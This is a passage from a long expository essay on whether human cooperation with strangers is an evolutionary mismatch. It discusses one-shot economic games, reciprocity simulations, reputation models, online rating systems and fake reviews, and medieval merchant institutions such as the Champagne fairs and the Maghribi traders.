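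Culture can change much faster. Boyd and Richerson report that over the last few centuries, societies in northern California shifted from clans with powerful chiefs towards a system in which individuals settled their own disputes. Among the Yurok, Hupa and Karok, every injury, including an insult, had a price, and holding a grudge after payment was a new offence. A Yurok man's sense of how to answer an insult may have been only a few generations old, and personal habits can be even more recent.

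An investigator therefore has to show a lag for each rule separately. Evidence that the rule exists in societies with very different customs would help, as would evidence that people still follow it after long experience of a setting where it works badly. Without such evidence, a rule that looks like a relic of the Stone Age may be a norm people learned from their grandparents, or a sensible response to present conditions.

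### What the premise has to claim

Most arguments for mismatch don't require that ancestral people lived in bands of thirty. An argument about kindness to strangers requires that encounters with untraceable people were so rare, or mistakes about them did so little harm, that people never acquired a separate rule for them. An argument about public anger requires that news of an offence stayed mostly among people who knew the offender, or knew someone who did.

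The scale of ancestral social life still matters when the modern environment is only moderately large. If people's ancestors often cooperated in groups of hundreds, it is hard to blame trouble in a firm of 200 employees on its size alone. But an online post can reach a million readers, over three hundred times as many people as gathered for the bunya harvest, where people could see one another.

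## Cooperation with strangers met only once

People's ancestors mostly dealt with others they were likely to meet again, so kindness to someone who will never reappear is an obvious candidate for a mismatch. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping in a restaurant abroad. Many travellers leave a tip even though the law doesn't require one, the waiter will never have a chance to repay it, and nobody they know is watching.

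### What people do in anonymous games

Economists study such behaviour with games in which people play for real money and never learn who their partners are. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum between herself and a stranger however she likes, and many give some away. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, about half of the players cooperate, according to *Humans expect generosity*.

In *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, Fehr and Henrich (2003) describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 7. So when the first player cooperates, the second can get 5 by cooperating or 7 by refusing. In experiments of this type, which usually also allow intermediate choices, 40 to 60% of second players give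 more when the first player has given more. Often another 40 to 60% give nothing, whatever the first player did.

People also pay to punish strangers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, but in industrialised societies most people turn down offers of less than 20%. Larger sums make little difference, even in an Indonesian study where players divided the equivalent of three months' income. In another experiment, first movers could spend a dollar to reduce the second mover's earnings by $2.50. Many did so when the second mover had given little, although the game was then over and they had nothing to gain.

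### Rules made for repeated life

Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, argue that cooperating with strangers met only once is maladaptive and evolved because it used to benefit the individuals who did it. On this view, helping partners and punishing cheats usually benefited people who met repeatedly. Anonymous one-shot encounters were too rare for a separate rule to evolve, so people who face them today follow the old rule even though it leaves them worse off.

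Hagen and Hammerstein conclude in *Game theory and human evolution* that the experiments expose limits in the models of the mind that economists and evolutionary biologists commonly use. A player may understand the instructions and still not act as those models predict.

Fehr and Henrich cite strong evidence that players behave differently depending on whether they will meet again. If the old rule took no account of this, they should behave much the same either way. In one experiment, players could contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group, and could punish members who gave too little. They contributed 95% of their money when the group stayed together, but only 60–70% when they met each group once. In another, people received ultimatum offers from ten different opponents. When later opponents could see how earlier offers had been answered, 82% of the people receiving offers immediately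 began to hold out for more.

These results rule out a heuristic that completely ignores the chance of meeting again, but a heuristic can respond to that chance and still start from too high an estimate of it. Players who contributed 60–70% in one-shot groups may have been overestimating it in this way. Some may also have contributed to avoid punishment, since the others could punish them before the game ended.

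Fehr and Henrich considered whether players secretly doubt the instructions. They asked 120 people after a series of one-shot games, and 96% said they had believed that they would meet new partners each time and remain anonymous. This is good evidence against conscious doubt, but it doesn't rule out an unconscious habit. Fehr and Henrich complain, with some justification, that defenders of the old-rule explanation seldom say how such a habit works or what evidence would count against it.

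### A disposition to cooperate without return

Fehr and Henrich prefer to explain behavior in the games by strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward kindness and punish norm violations at a personal loss, without expecting anything in return. They think this disposition is itself an adaptation. If so, it never depended on repayment, and the lack of repayment in a one-shot game is not a sign of mismatch.

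Their case against the old-rule explanation relies on the threshold for reciprocity. Suppose cooperation is beneficial only when the chance of meeting again is above 0.7. Ancestral people who had encounters both above and below that threshold would have done best by learning to tell the two kinds apart. Anyone who could recognise that a chance of 0.5 is too low should easily recognise that a chance of zero is too low as well.

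Foragers needed to distinguish strangers from friends. Many Aboriginal Australian groups had rituals for bringing strangers peacefully into camp, and usually killed strangers who didn't perform them. Foragers in Tierra del Fuego killed several of Magellan's crew who approached a camp without the proper ritual. Peaceful contact was also common. An average Ju/'hoan adult with grown children had about 24 long-term exchange partners, and visitors to a distant partner's camp shared water and meat with people they hardly knew. But the camp's residents could trace a visitor through the partner, so these visits are weak evidence that foragers did favours for strangers they couldn't trace.

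Strong reciprocity also needs an explanation, because people who give up resources to help and punish others should do worse than selfish members of the same group. Fehr and Henrich describe a model by the economist Herbert Gintis in which groups sometimes face famine or war. Members of a group that may soon perish have little reason to help each other in the hope of future favours, so direct reciprocity fails when they most need help. Groups with more strong reciprocators are more likely to survive, which can offset the losses that strong reciprocators suffer within each group. The model produces a lasting mixture of selfish and reciprocal people, much like the mixture in the experiments.

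### A bet on meeting again

Both explanations assume that refusing is the best policy in a one-shot encounter. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) points out that people rarely know for certain that an encounter is one-shot. Delton and Krasnow (2014) later gave the example of a traveller at an airport who won't share a cab with a stranger, then loses a job over the refusal because the stranger is the head of a department. The traveller would have lost very little by sharing the cab, even if the two had never met again.

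When one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, a good rule makes the less harmful mistake more often to avoid the worse one. Psychologists call this error management. Delton and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether it could produce cooperation in one-shot encounters.

The simulation randomly pairs 500 agents in each generation. Some pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once and others play it repeatedly. The agents don't know which kind of pair they are in, but each receives a cue, a number that tends to be higher in repeated pairs. The agent combines this cue with the true proportion of repeated pairs, which it knows, and adopts whichever belief is more probable. If it believes that the encounter is one-shot, an inherited number sets its probability of cooperating anyway. An agent can either cooperate by playing tit-for-tat or defect in every round. Agents leave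 offspring in proportion to their winnings, and the inherited numbers sometimes mutate. The simulation runs for 10,000 generations.

The first agents in the simulations almost never cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-shot. In one set of runs, a favour reduced the giver's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 3, half of the pairs were repeated, and agents who believed an encounter was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. Agents with this belief evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated pairs averaged five meetings, and 96% of the time when they averaged ten. When clearer cues made the belief wrong only 7% of the time, agents who held it cooperated 47% of the time with an average of ten meetings per repeated pair.

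The payoffs explain most of this. Two cooperators earn 20 each over ten rounds, whereas an agent who always refuses gets 3 from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. Refusing in a repeated pair therefore loses 17, while cooperating in a one-shot pair loses 1. With a 16% chance that the pair is repeated, the expected loss is about 2.7 from refusing and 0.84 from cooperating, so cooperating is the better bet.

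Cooperating with strangers would be less worthwhile if trusting one could be fatal, as it was for Magellan's men. In this example, cooperation stops being worthwhile once the average loss from a mistaken favour rises from 1 to a little over 3. Error management explains small courtesies such as tipping better than it explains letting an armed stranger into the camp.

Delton and colleagues call such cooperation "irrational", with the quotation marks, because the agents act against their own beliefs. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, find that the evolved behaviour is exactly what an unbiased rational agent would choose. An agent in this simulation that thinks an encounter is "one-shot" may still see a 16% chance that it will be repeated, which is enough to justify a small gamble. The simulation therefore shows no mismatch,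 because the agents know how often encounters repeat and respond sensibly.

### When the old odds no longer apply

A mismatch can arise when repeated encounters become more or less common and people keep acting as if they hadn't. Unlike the helpers in the roadside example, helpers here have a sign of who will return, but they also have to know how common repeated encounters are.

Suppose that cooperating costs 1 and that a lasting relationship is worth 10. It makes sense to cooperate when the chance of repetition is above 0.1. Suppose also that a cue suggesting "one-shot", such as a foreign accent, appears in 80% of one-shot encounters and 10% of repeated ones. If 90% of all encounters repeat, the chance that an encounter will repeat despite the cue is

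(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.53.

If only 10% of encounters repeat, the same calculation gives 0.014. The accent is equally informative in both worlds, but it should change behaviour only in the second:

| | 90% of encounters repeat | 10% of encounters repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repetition after the cue | 0.53 | 0.014 |
| Best response to the cue | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Average gain from cooperating with everyone | 8 | 0 |
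| Average gain from refusing only after the cue | 7.27 | 0.63 |

Someone who grew up in the first world will cooperate with everyone. If she moves to the second and keeps her old estimate, she gains nothing on average, while a neighbour with an accurate estimate gains 0.63 per encounter. Cooperating is a mistake only when she sees the cue, because without it the chance of repetition is still one third.

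An outdated estimate of how often encounters repeat does not justify every favour. For someone who assumes that 90% of encounters repeat, refusing is best only if a cue is more than 81 times as common in one-shot encounters as in repeated ones. The accent is only eight times as common in one-shot encounters. An experimenter's promise that two players will never meet might well pass this test, if the players weigh it properly. An outdated estimate can explain generosity in the laboratory only if spoken or written promises have less influence on people's choices than on their stated beliefs.

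### Wary beginnings

Zimmermann and Efferson also object that Delton's agents are far too rigid. The agents can't change their behavior when they learn more about how long a relationship will last, and they can cooperate only by playing tit-for-tat. Zimmermann and Efferson show that one-shot cooperation no longer evolves reliably if agents can adjust to such information. They credit Zefferman's *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation* with showing that one-shot cooperation also fails to evolve reliably when other forms of reciprocity are available.

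Suppose, using the earlier payoffs, that a wary player refuses at the first meeting, accepts one refusal in return, and cooperates from then on. Over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, she receives 3, loses 1, and then earns 2 in each of the other eight. Her total is 18, only 2 less than if she had cooperated from the start. With a 16% chance of repetition, her wariness loses her an expected 0.32 but saves her an expected 0.84, so it is now the better policy.

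Delton's result depends on first impressions being very hard to repair. They sometimes are, as when a traveller offends a future employer who has many other candidates. But a shopkeeper who is cool towards a new customer can usually be friendlier when the customer returns.

### Reciprocity combined with group competition

In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard, Fehr and colleagues question whether repeated meetings could have produced reliable cooperation in the first place. Fehr had defended strong reciprocity two decades earlier. In their simulations, two players take turns giving each other any part of a sum of money, and the recipient gets twice the amount given. Some players return more than they received, and others less.

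A third type of player returns more than a stingy partner gave but less than a generous partner gave. Models of the prisoner's dilemma usually leave this type out because players in that game can only help or refuse. When Efferson and colleagues included it, cooperation collapsed. At first, players who returned more than they received took over, and soon everyone was giving nearly the maximum. At that level, players' rules rarely affected what they gave, so random changes in the rules accumulated. Players of the third type could then invade, and players who returned less than they received eventually replaced them. Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

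Competition between groups alone also failed to sustain cooperation unless few people moved between groups, the richer group was very likely to win, and groups kept their gains until they competed. Otherwise, migration made the groups too similar or carried their gains away. But repeated meetings and group competition together produced cooperation under a wide range of conditions, because cooperative groups won often enough to stop their members' rules from drifting. People in these simulations became generous towards members of their own group and much less generous towards outsiders.

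Efferson and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka, two farming peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Each player received five kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer, and played once with an anonymous partner whose group they knew. First movers gave more to their own group. Second movers tended to return more than they received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was from the other. Of the explanations Efferson and colleagues modelled, only the combined one reliably predicted this.

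The experiment shows that people treat one-shot partners differently according to their group, but it can't show whether the difference is inherited, because Ngenika and Perepka children could learn it from their parents. If the combined explanation is right, a history of repeated meetings is part of the reason people are kind to a stranger from their own group, but not all of it.

### Habits from daily life

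People could also bring habits they learned during their own lives into the laboratory. The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues call this idea the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, so it becomes a habit, and they follow the habit in one-shot games unless they stop to think. The hypothesis predicts that people who must decide quickly will give more than people who must wait.

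Rand and two colleagues reported in 2012 that people cooperate more with strangers when they have to decide quickly. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of their experiments and found almost no difference between players told to hurry and players told to wait. Many of the players told to hurry missed the deadline. The effect reappeared when the analysis left them out, but that comparison is unreliable because people who answer promptly may already differ from those who don't. Later meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, report a small average effect. In at least one of them, the effect came entirely from a handful of studies that told players to rely on their emotions.

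These failures count against the claim that cooperation is people's first impulse, but people could still carry habits from one setting to another. Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand tested this more directly. They had some people play prisoner's dilemmas that usually lasted long enough for cooperation to pay, and others play games that usually ended almost at once. Everyone then played the same one-shot games with strangers, and those who had played the longer games gave more.

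This is the best evidence that repeated dealings can make people more generous in one-shot encounters. It also suggests that any mismatch these habits cause may be brief, since a single session was enough to change them.

Habits from daily life don't always carry over to economic games. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner played dictator and ultimatum games with Ju/'hoansi in the Kalahari, then tracked what they did with their winnings. Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours?* quotes her finding that the players were stingy and did not punish in the games, but were generous and did punish in daily life. If people automatically treated every partner as a lifelong neighbour, the Ju/'hoansi should have been generous in the games too. They seem to have recognised that the usual obligations didn't apply.

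## Reputation among people who do not know one another

Two people who will never meet again may still have acquaintances in common. A traveller who cheats an innkeeper can avoid that inn afterwards, but innkeepers in the next town may turn him away if they have heard what he did. Indirect reciprocity depends on such stories reaching the people who need them, which can become harder as communities grow.

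### How much people have to know

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how often people must know a stranger's record for cooperation to last. A simple version of the argument supposes that everyone in a community helps unless they know that the person in need has refused to help others. Helping costs c and gives the recipient b, and q is the chance that a possible helper knows the other person's record. Over one turn as helper and one turn in need, a member who follows the rule pays c and receives b. A cheat pays nothing, but only people who don't know his record will help him, so he receives b(1 − q) on average. Following the rule is the better policy when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to

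q > c/b.

This is the threshold for direct reciprocity, with the chance of knowing a record in place of the chance of meeting again.

If a favour again costs 1 and is worth 3, q must exceed one third. Suppose that each person can keep track of 150 others and meets members of the community at random:

| Size of community | q | Average gain from following the rule | Average gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
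| 200 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 450 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 2 | 2.96 |

The rule stops working at about 450 people. If people could keep track of a thousand others, which is a generous reading of the evidence from foragers, the limit would rise to about 3,000, the size of the gatherings for the bunya harvest.

Real people don't meet at random. If six in ten of a resident's dealings in the town of 10,000 are with the 150 people she keeps track of, her q is 0.6, well above the threshold. So the size of a town is a poor guide to whether reputation works there. But she is still exposed to a cheat who seeks out people who have never heard of him.

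Cheats also start with a clean record, so a community needs time to identify them. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, each person is randomly either able to help or in need in each round, and cooperation is stable only if the average number of rounds exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same payoffs, this threshold is 2.6 rounds when q is 0.75 and 11 rounds when q is 0.4.

Their computer simulations show a similar effect of group size. About ten onlookers saw each act, whatever the group's size. Over many generations, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, although individuals had the same number of encounters in each. Even when everyone knew every record, cooperation rose and fell. Where nearly everyone helps, people who check records do no better than those who help indiscriminately, so checking can die out by chance.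 Cheats then return until people who check records drive them out again.

The threshold does not appear in the model in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, where help and reputation vary by degrees. There, incomplete information mainly slows the community's return to a settled state. This result is more reassuring for a community whose members eventually see how the others act than for a market whose members never do.

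### Judging a refusal

Nowak and Sigmund's simulations used image scoring, in which a person's score rises by one for each act of help and falls by one for each refusal, regardless of who was refused. Anyone who punishes a cheat by withholding help therefore damages their own reputation. If Anna refuses to help Ben because he has cheated his neighbours, her score falls. Carl may then refuse to help Anna, which lowers his score too.

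A standing rule excuses Anna because Ben deserved the refusal. *Stern-Judging* defends a harsher rule, under which helping a cheat is itself an offence. The table shows what happens to the good name of someone who has a chance to help:

| Conduct | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a person in good repute | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Refuses a person in good repute | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it |
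| Helps a cheat | Keeps it | Keeps it | Loses it |
| Refuses a cheat | Loses it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, now known as the leading eight, that can keep cooperation stable. Image scoring is not one of them. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out exactly which rules are stable when people sometimes make mistakes, assuming everyone shares the same opinion of each person. Most of this theory concerns one helper and one person in need, but *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends it to interactions among more than two people.

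The fairer rules require onlookers to know more. An onlooker who uses image scoring only has to see that Anna refused, but one who uses a standing rule must also know what Ben did. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that onlookers, like possible helpers, may lack this information. If people in the town of 10,000 meet at random, an onlooker knows Ben's record only 1.5% of the time, so nearly every justified refusal would look like meanness.

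### How one mistake spreads

Ohtsuki and Iwasa also assumed that reputations are public. As *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains, this is as if a central authority rated each person and everyone else accepted the rating. People who judge for themselves may see different events or misread the same one. Once they disagree about someone, they also disagree about how others ought to treat that person.

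Suppose that five villagers, Anna, Ben, Carl, Dora and Ed, all use a standing rule and begin by thinking well of each other.

1. Anna helps Ben, but Dora misreads the scene and believes that Anna refused. Dora now thinks badly of Anna.
2. Anna needs help and Dora refuses, believing that Anna deserves it. Anna, Ben and Carl see no excuse for this and think badly of Dora. Ed is away and hears nothing.
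3. Dora needs help and Carl refuses. Anna and Ben approve, but Ed still thinks well of Dora, so he thinks badly of Carl. So does Dora.

Nobody has cheated, but two people have gone without help, and three of the five villagers have a bad reputation with at least one other. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, describe this kind of community by the proportion of people who think well of each member. Of the other four villagers, three now think well of Anna, two of Carl and one of Dora. Stern judging would make matters worse, because Anna, Ben and Carl would also think badly of anyone who helped Dora. Computer simulations suggest that the leading eight break down when information is private, scarce and incomplete, as it is here.

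If the village keeps one public record and Dora's mistake goes into it, everyone thinks badly of Anna and excuses Dora for refusing to help her. This is unfair to Anna, but she can recover her good name by helping the next person, and nobody else loses theirs. A public record can be as wrong as a private opinion, but everyone shares the error, so it doesn't lead to a quarrel. Gossip can have a similar effect if Dora complains about Anna to Ben, who knows what happened.

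Villagers could also keep a tally for each person instead of sorting people into good and bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* takes this approach. If Dora had seen Anna help four times, one apparent refusal would lower Anna's tally to three, and Dora would still help her.

### Ratings in place of gossip

Online marketplaces keep ratings for millions of people who have no acquaintances in common, much as merchants' coalitions and courts once kept records for smaller numbers of strangers. A rating system can replace gossip only if people can see an accurate record and agree on what it means, and if cheats cannot easily escape their record by taking a new name.

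On eBay, the buyer usually paid first and then waited for the goods, so buyers took more risk than sellers. After a sale, each could give the other a positive, neutral or negative rating. eBay displayed a seller's score beside everything the seller offered. The score was the number of users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. A buyer could therefore check any seller's score however large the market became, so q in the model was close to 1.

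Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much a good score was worth. One of them, John Swanson, was an established postcard dealer with a score above 2,000. He offered 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage postcards. In each pair, one lot was randomly assigned to his usual identity and the other to one of seven new ones. He gave buyers the same information and service under every identity. In the 198 usable pairs, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established identity, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. He sold 63% of the lots offered under the established identity and 56% of those offered under the new ones.

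The estimate is imprecise, and some of the difference may not be due to the public score. People who had previously left feedback for Swanson accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots sold under his usual identity, but only 11% on the other lots. These buyers may have trusted him because of their own dealings with him, which would be direct reciprocity. In a laboratory experiment that Resnick and colleagues describe, people trusted strangers more when they could see how the strangers had behaved before, but still less than they trusted partners they met repeatedly.

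A follow-up experiment gave some of the new identities one or two negative ratings and offered 35 more pairs of lots. The identities with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet buyers had good reason to pay attention to such ratings. Among real eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5% of sales led to a complaint or a neutral rating if the seller already had one of these, compared with 0.71% if the seller had none. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which hardly differed between the two groups, and didn't click through to the details, which were open to everyone. An earlier study supports this explanation, as it found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

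Sellers could also escape a bad record by registering again. If buyers trusted newcomers as much as anyone else, a cheat could do this after every sale, so buyers have to treat all newcomers with some suspicion. The 8.1% premium gives a rough idea of the penalty. If a dealer with a strong record takes $15 for a lot, never posts it, and starts again under a new name, earning $1.23 less on each sale, he has to sell about twelve lots before he has lost as much as he took. He would probably keep losing money after that, because the new identities in the experiment received up to 17 positive ratings without any measurable rise in their prices. The losses would soon exceed the gain for a dealer who sells dozens of lots a week, but not for someone about to leave the market.

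Honest newcomers face the same suspicion. *Harvesting Ratings* finds that new sellers who offer discounts to collect good ratings make it harder for high-quality newcomers to build a reputation and discourage them from entering the market.

### Kindness and fear among raters

Ratings are useful only if people are willing to criticise. Filippas, Horton and Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2022) that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Better sellers may explain part of the rise, but in one marketplace at least 35–45% of it came from raters applying lower standards, according to their earlier paper *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017).

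Average ratings may rise because raters do not want to harm the seller. Where most sellers get five stars, a four may lose a seller business, so a considerate customer gives five and pushes the average higher. When one marketplace introduced a new kind of private feedback, raters were candid, but scores began to inflate once the marketplace made the feedback public. People can still see the record, but they no longer agree on what it means. A first-time customer may read 4.6 stars as high praise, while a regular customer reads it as a warning.

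Overlooking small faults is often a good rule among acquaintances, who can still warn a friend in private. A customer on a website can picture the seller a bad rating would hurt, but not the later customers it would help. The rise in ratings could therefore be a mismatch. It could also be self-interest, since a customer gains nothing from an honest complaint and may get an angry message in return.

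Fear of retaliation also distorted reviews on Airbnb, where hosts and guests review each other. Before 2014 the company published each review as soon as it arrived, so whoever wrote second could answer a bad review with another. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, report a large experiment in which Airbnb hid some users' reviews until both sides had written one or, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, until two weeks had passed since checkout.

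Tit-for-tat can keep two neighbours honest with each other, but on Airbnb it gave hosts and guests a reason to mislead other users. When Airbnb hid reviews until both parties had submitted one or the review period had ended, people wrote more reviews, retaliated less and gave lower ratings. The reviews became somewhat more accurate, but Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, in which bad sellers crowd out good ones because customers can't tell them apart.

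### Bought reviews

Some sellers pay for a good record. They recruit customers in private Facebook groups to order a product on Amazon, post a five-star review and receive a refund through PayPal. Economists who monitored these groups between March and October 2020 found about 23 of them on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

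The economists had research assistants identify about 1,500 of the products between October 2019 and June 2020, then tracked them on Amazon. When recruiting began, the number of new reviews each week nearly doubled, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and weekly sales rose from about 16 to 20 units. Sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reviews. But the economists used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy as a separate test and found that manipulated ratings increase sales substantially.

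After sellers stopped recruiting people to write fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Many customers had evidently received something worse than they expected. The increase was especially large for products on sale for less than 60 days, which is evidence against the idea that fake reviews do little harm because sellers use them to get good new products noticed.

Paid reviews make a seller's record inaccurate, and they may also make praise from many people a less reliable cue. If thirty villagers praised a baker, a disappointed customer could find them again and complain. On Amazon, a seller may have paid thirty strangers to praise it. A buyer who gives the two groups equal weight may be applying an old rule where it no longer works. We can't confirm this from the sales figures, because following the ratings may still be sensible for someone with no other information.

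Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews for these products, compared with 23% for competing products. Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The products kept their improved positions in Amazon's search results for months, even after Amazon deleted many of the reviews. Lowering a product's position when its reviews are deleted could make buying reviews unprofitable.

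## Institutions that extended cooperation to strangers

Medieval merchants regularly did business beyond the reach of their own rulers. They had no public ratings of one another, and a merchant who cheated a foreigner could go home with the money. Long-distance trade in Europe still grew, and social scientists usually credit institutions, meaning rules and some way of enforcing them.

Institutions can supply several things that strangers lack. The fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century, and they provide most of the examples here:

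| What the institution supplies | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Six fairs a year, rotating among the same four towns | Merchants expect to meet again |
| Identification | Contracts under an official seal | A debtor can't easily deny his promise |
| Sanction | Courts that can fine, imprison or seize goods | Cheating is riskier, even if no other merchant hears of it |
| A shared standard | Rules about weights and measures | Buyers and sellers agree on what counts as cheating |
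| A new motive | A norm of fairness to everyone, or fear of a watchful god | People may be honest when nobody could catch them |

A merchant who expects to meet a trading partner again can rely on the old rule of returning favours. If he can have the partner's goods seized, he needs such rules less. Institutions may therefore have made old rules work again or replaced them. People's social instincts may have changed very little if institutions only restored the conditions that old rules need. But if institutions gave people new motives, those instincts are more flexible than many claims of mismatch assume.

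### A judge without police

Medieval merchants developed their own commercial code, the law merchant, and often chose judges from among themselves. A judge could rule against a foreign trader but had little power over him once he had left. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a model to explain why such rulings might still have worked.

In the model, traders play a prisoner's dilemma in which two honest traders earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. No two traders meet twice. Reputation could still keep them honest if they learned how their partners had treated others, but when traders know only about their own dealings, they all cheat.

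Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who keeps records. Each round has six steps:

1. Each trader can pay a fee to ask whether the other has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A victim can complain to the judge, at some expense, but only if he paid the fee beforehand.
4. The judge finds out what happened and awards damages if the complaint is justified.
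5. The cheat decides whether to pay, and nobody can force him.
6. If he refuses, the judge adds this to his record.

Traders deal honestly only when both have consulted the judge and neither has an unpaid judgment. This system can work even in quite unfavourable conditions. Suppose that cheating an honest partner earns 7, consulting the judge costs one third, complaining costs 3, and the victim receives only half of what the cheat gives up, because wealth is hard to transfer over long distances. Each future round is worth 90% as much as the one before, so all future rounds together are worth nine times the profit from one. An honest trader earns 1 per round and keeps two thirds of it after the fee, so his future in the market is worth 6.

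If clearing his name costs the cheat 6, he ends up with 1, the same as he would have earned by trading honestly. He has no reason to refuse to pay, because he would then lose future trade also worth 6. The victim receives 3, just enough to cover the cost of complaining. If trade were less frequent, so that each round was worth only 80% of the one before, future trade would be worth only 2.67 to the cheat, so he would keep the money and leave.

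The fee also keeps traders from leaving the checking of records to others. Each trader would like to avoid the expense, but one who doesn't check can't complain if he is cheated, so his partner will cheat him. Traders therefore check records out of self-interest, which also protects everyone else.

Milgrom and colleagues conclude that judges made reputation more effective instead of replacing it. The traders in their model still follow the old rule of shunning people who cheat others. For a fee, the judge tells them whether a stranger has cheated, which is all they need to know to follow the rule.

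### Who enforced contracts in Champagne

The model shows that trade could have survived without state enforcement, but not that it did. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne, who earned large revenues from the fairs, ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens. The wardens were holding court throughout each fair by the 1220s, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

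Merchants could also choose among competing courts. Three of the fair towns had their own courts, and a priory in Provins took over all jurisdiction in the town for the first week of its autumn fair. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition gave courts a reason to judge foreigners impartially.

Outside their own territory, the counts had to rely more on threats to exclude people from the fairs. In 1242–3, some Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs. The count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. The fair-wardens made a similar threat against the people of Artois in the 1280s, after a toll-keeper there imprisoned a travelling merchant.

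The economic historian Avner Greif argues that medieval towns regularly used such collective reprisals. If a merchant defaulted and his home court gave no compensation, the victim's court could seize the property of any of his fellow townsmen. Even if the two merchants never met again, their towns would continue to deal with each other. Edwards and Ogilvie deny that this system enforced contracts in Champagne. The threats against Piacenza and Artois at least show that rulers treated a stranger they could not trace as a member of a group they could trace, which foragers could often do too.

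Champagne therefore only partly fits the model. Inside the county, a merchant could rely on courts with real power and had less need to know a stranger's record. Exclusion from future trade, the model's only means of enforcement, mattered more where the counts had no officers.

### The Maghribi traders

Greif's best-known case concerns the Maghribis, Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could avoid a voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

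Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that a group of medieval merchants kept their agents from cheating by forming what he called a coalition. Members hired only other members as agents, and none would hire an agent who had cheated any of them. Greif also explained why merchants who had lost nothing would join the boycott. A known cheat can expect little future work, so he has less to lose by cheating again, and a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

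The evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader suspected of embezzling a Maghribi's money, complained in one letter that nobody had been repudiated as much as he had. Greif reports that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as their agent.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, object that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. The Maghribis formed legal partnerships, used Jewish courts and also went into business with outsiders. They could take a dispute on to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay.

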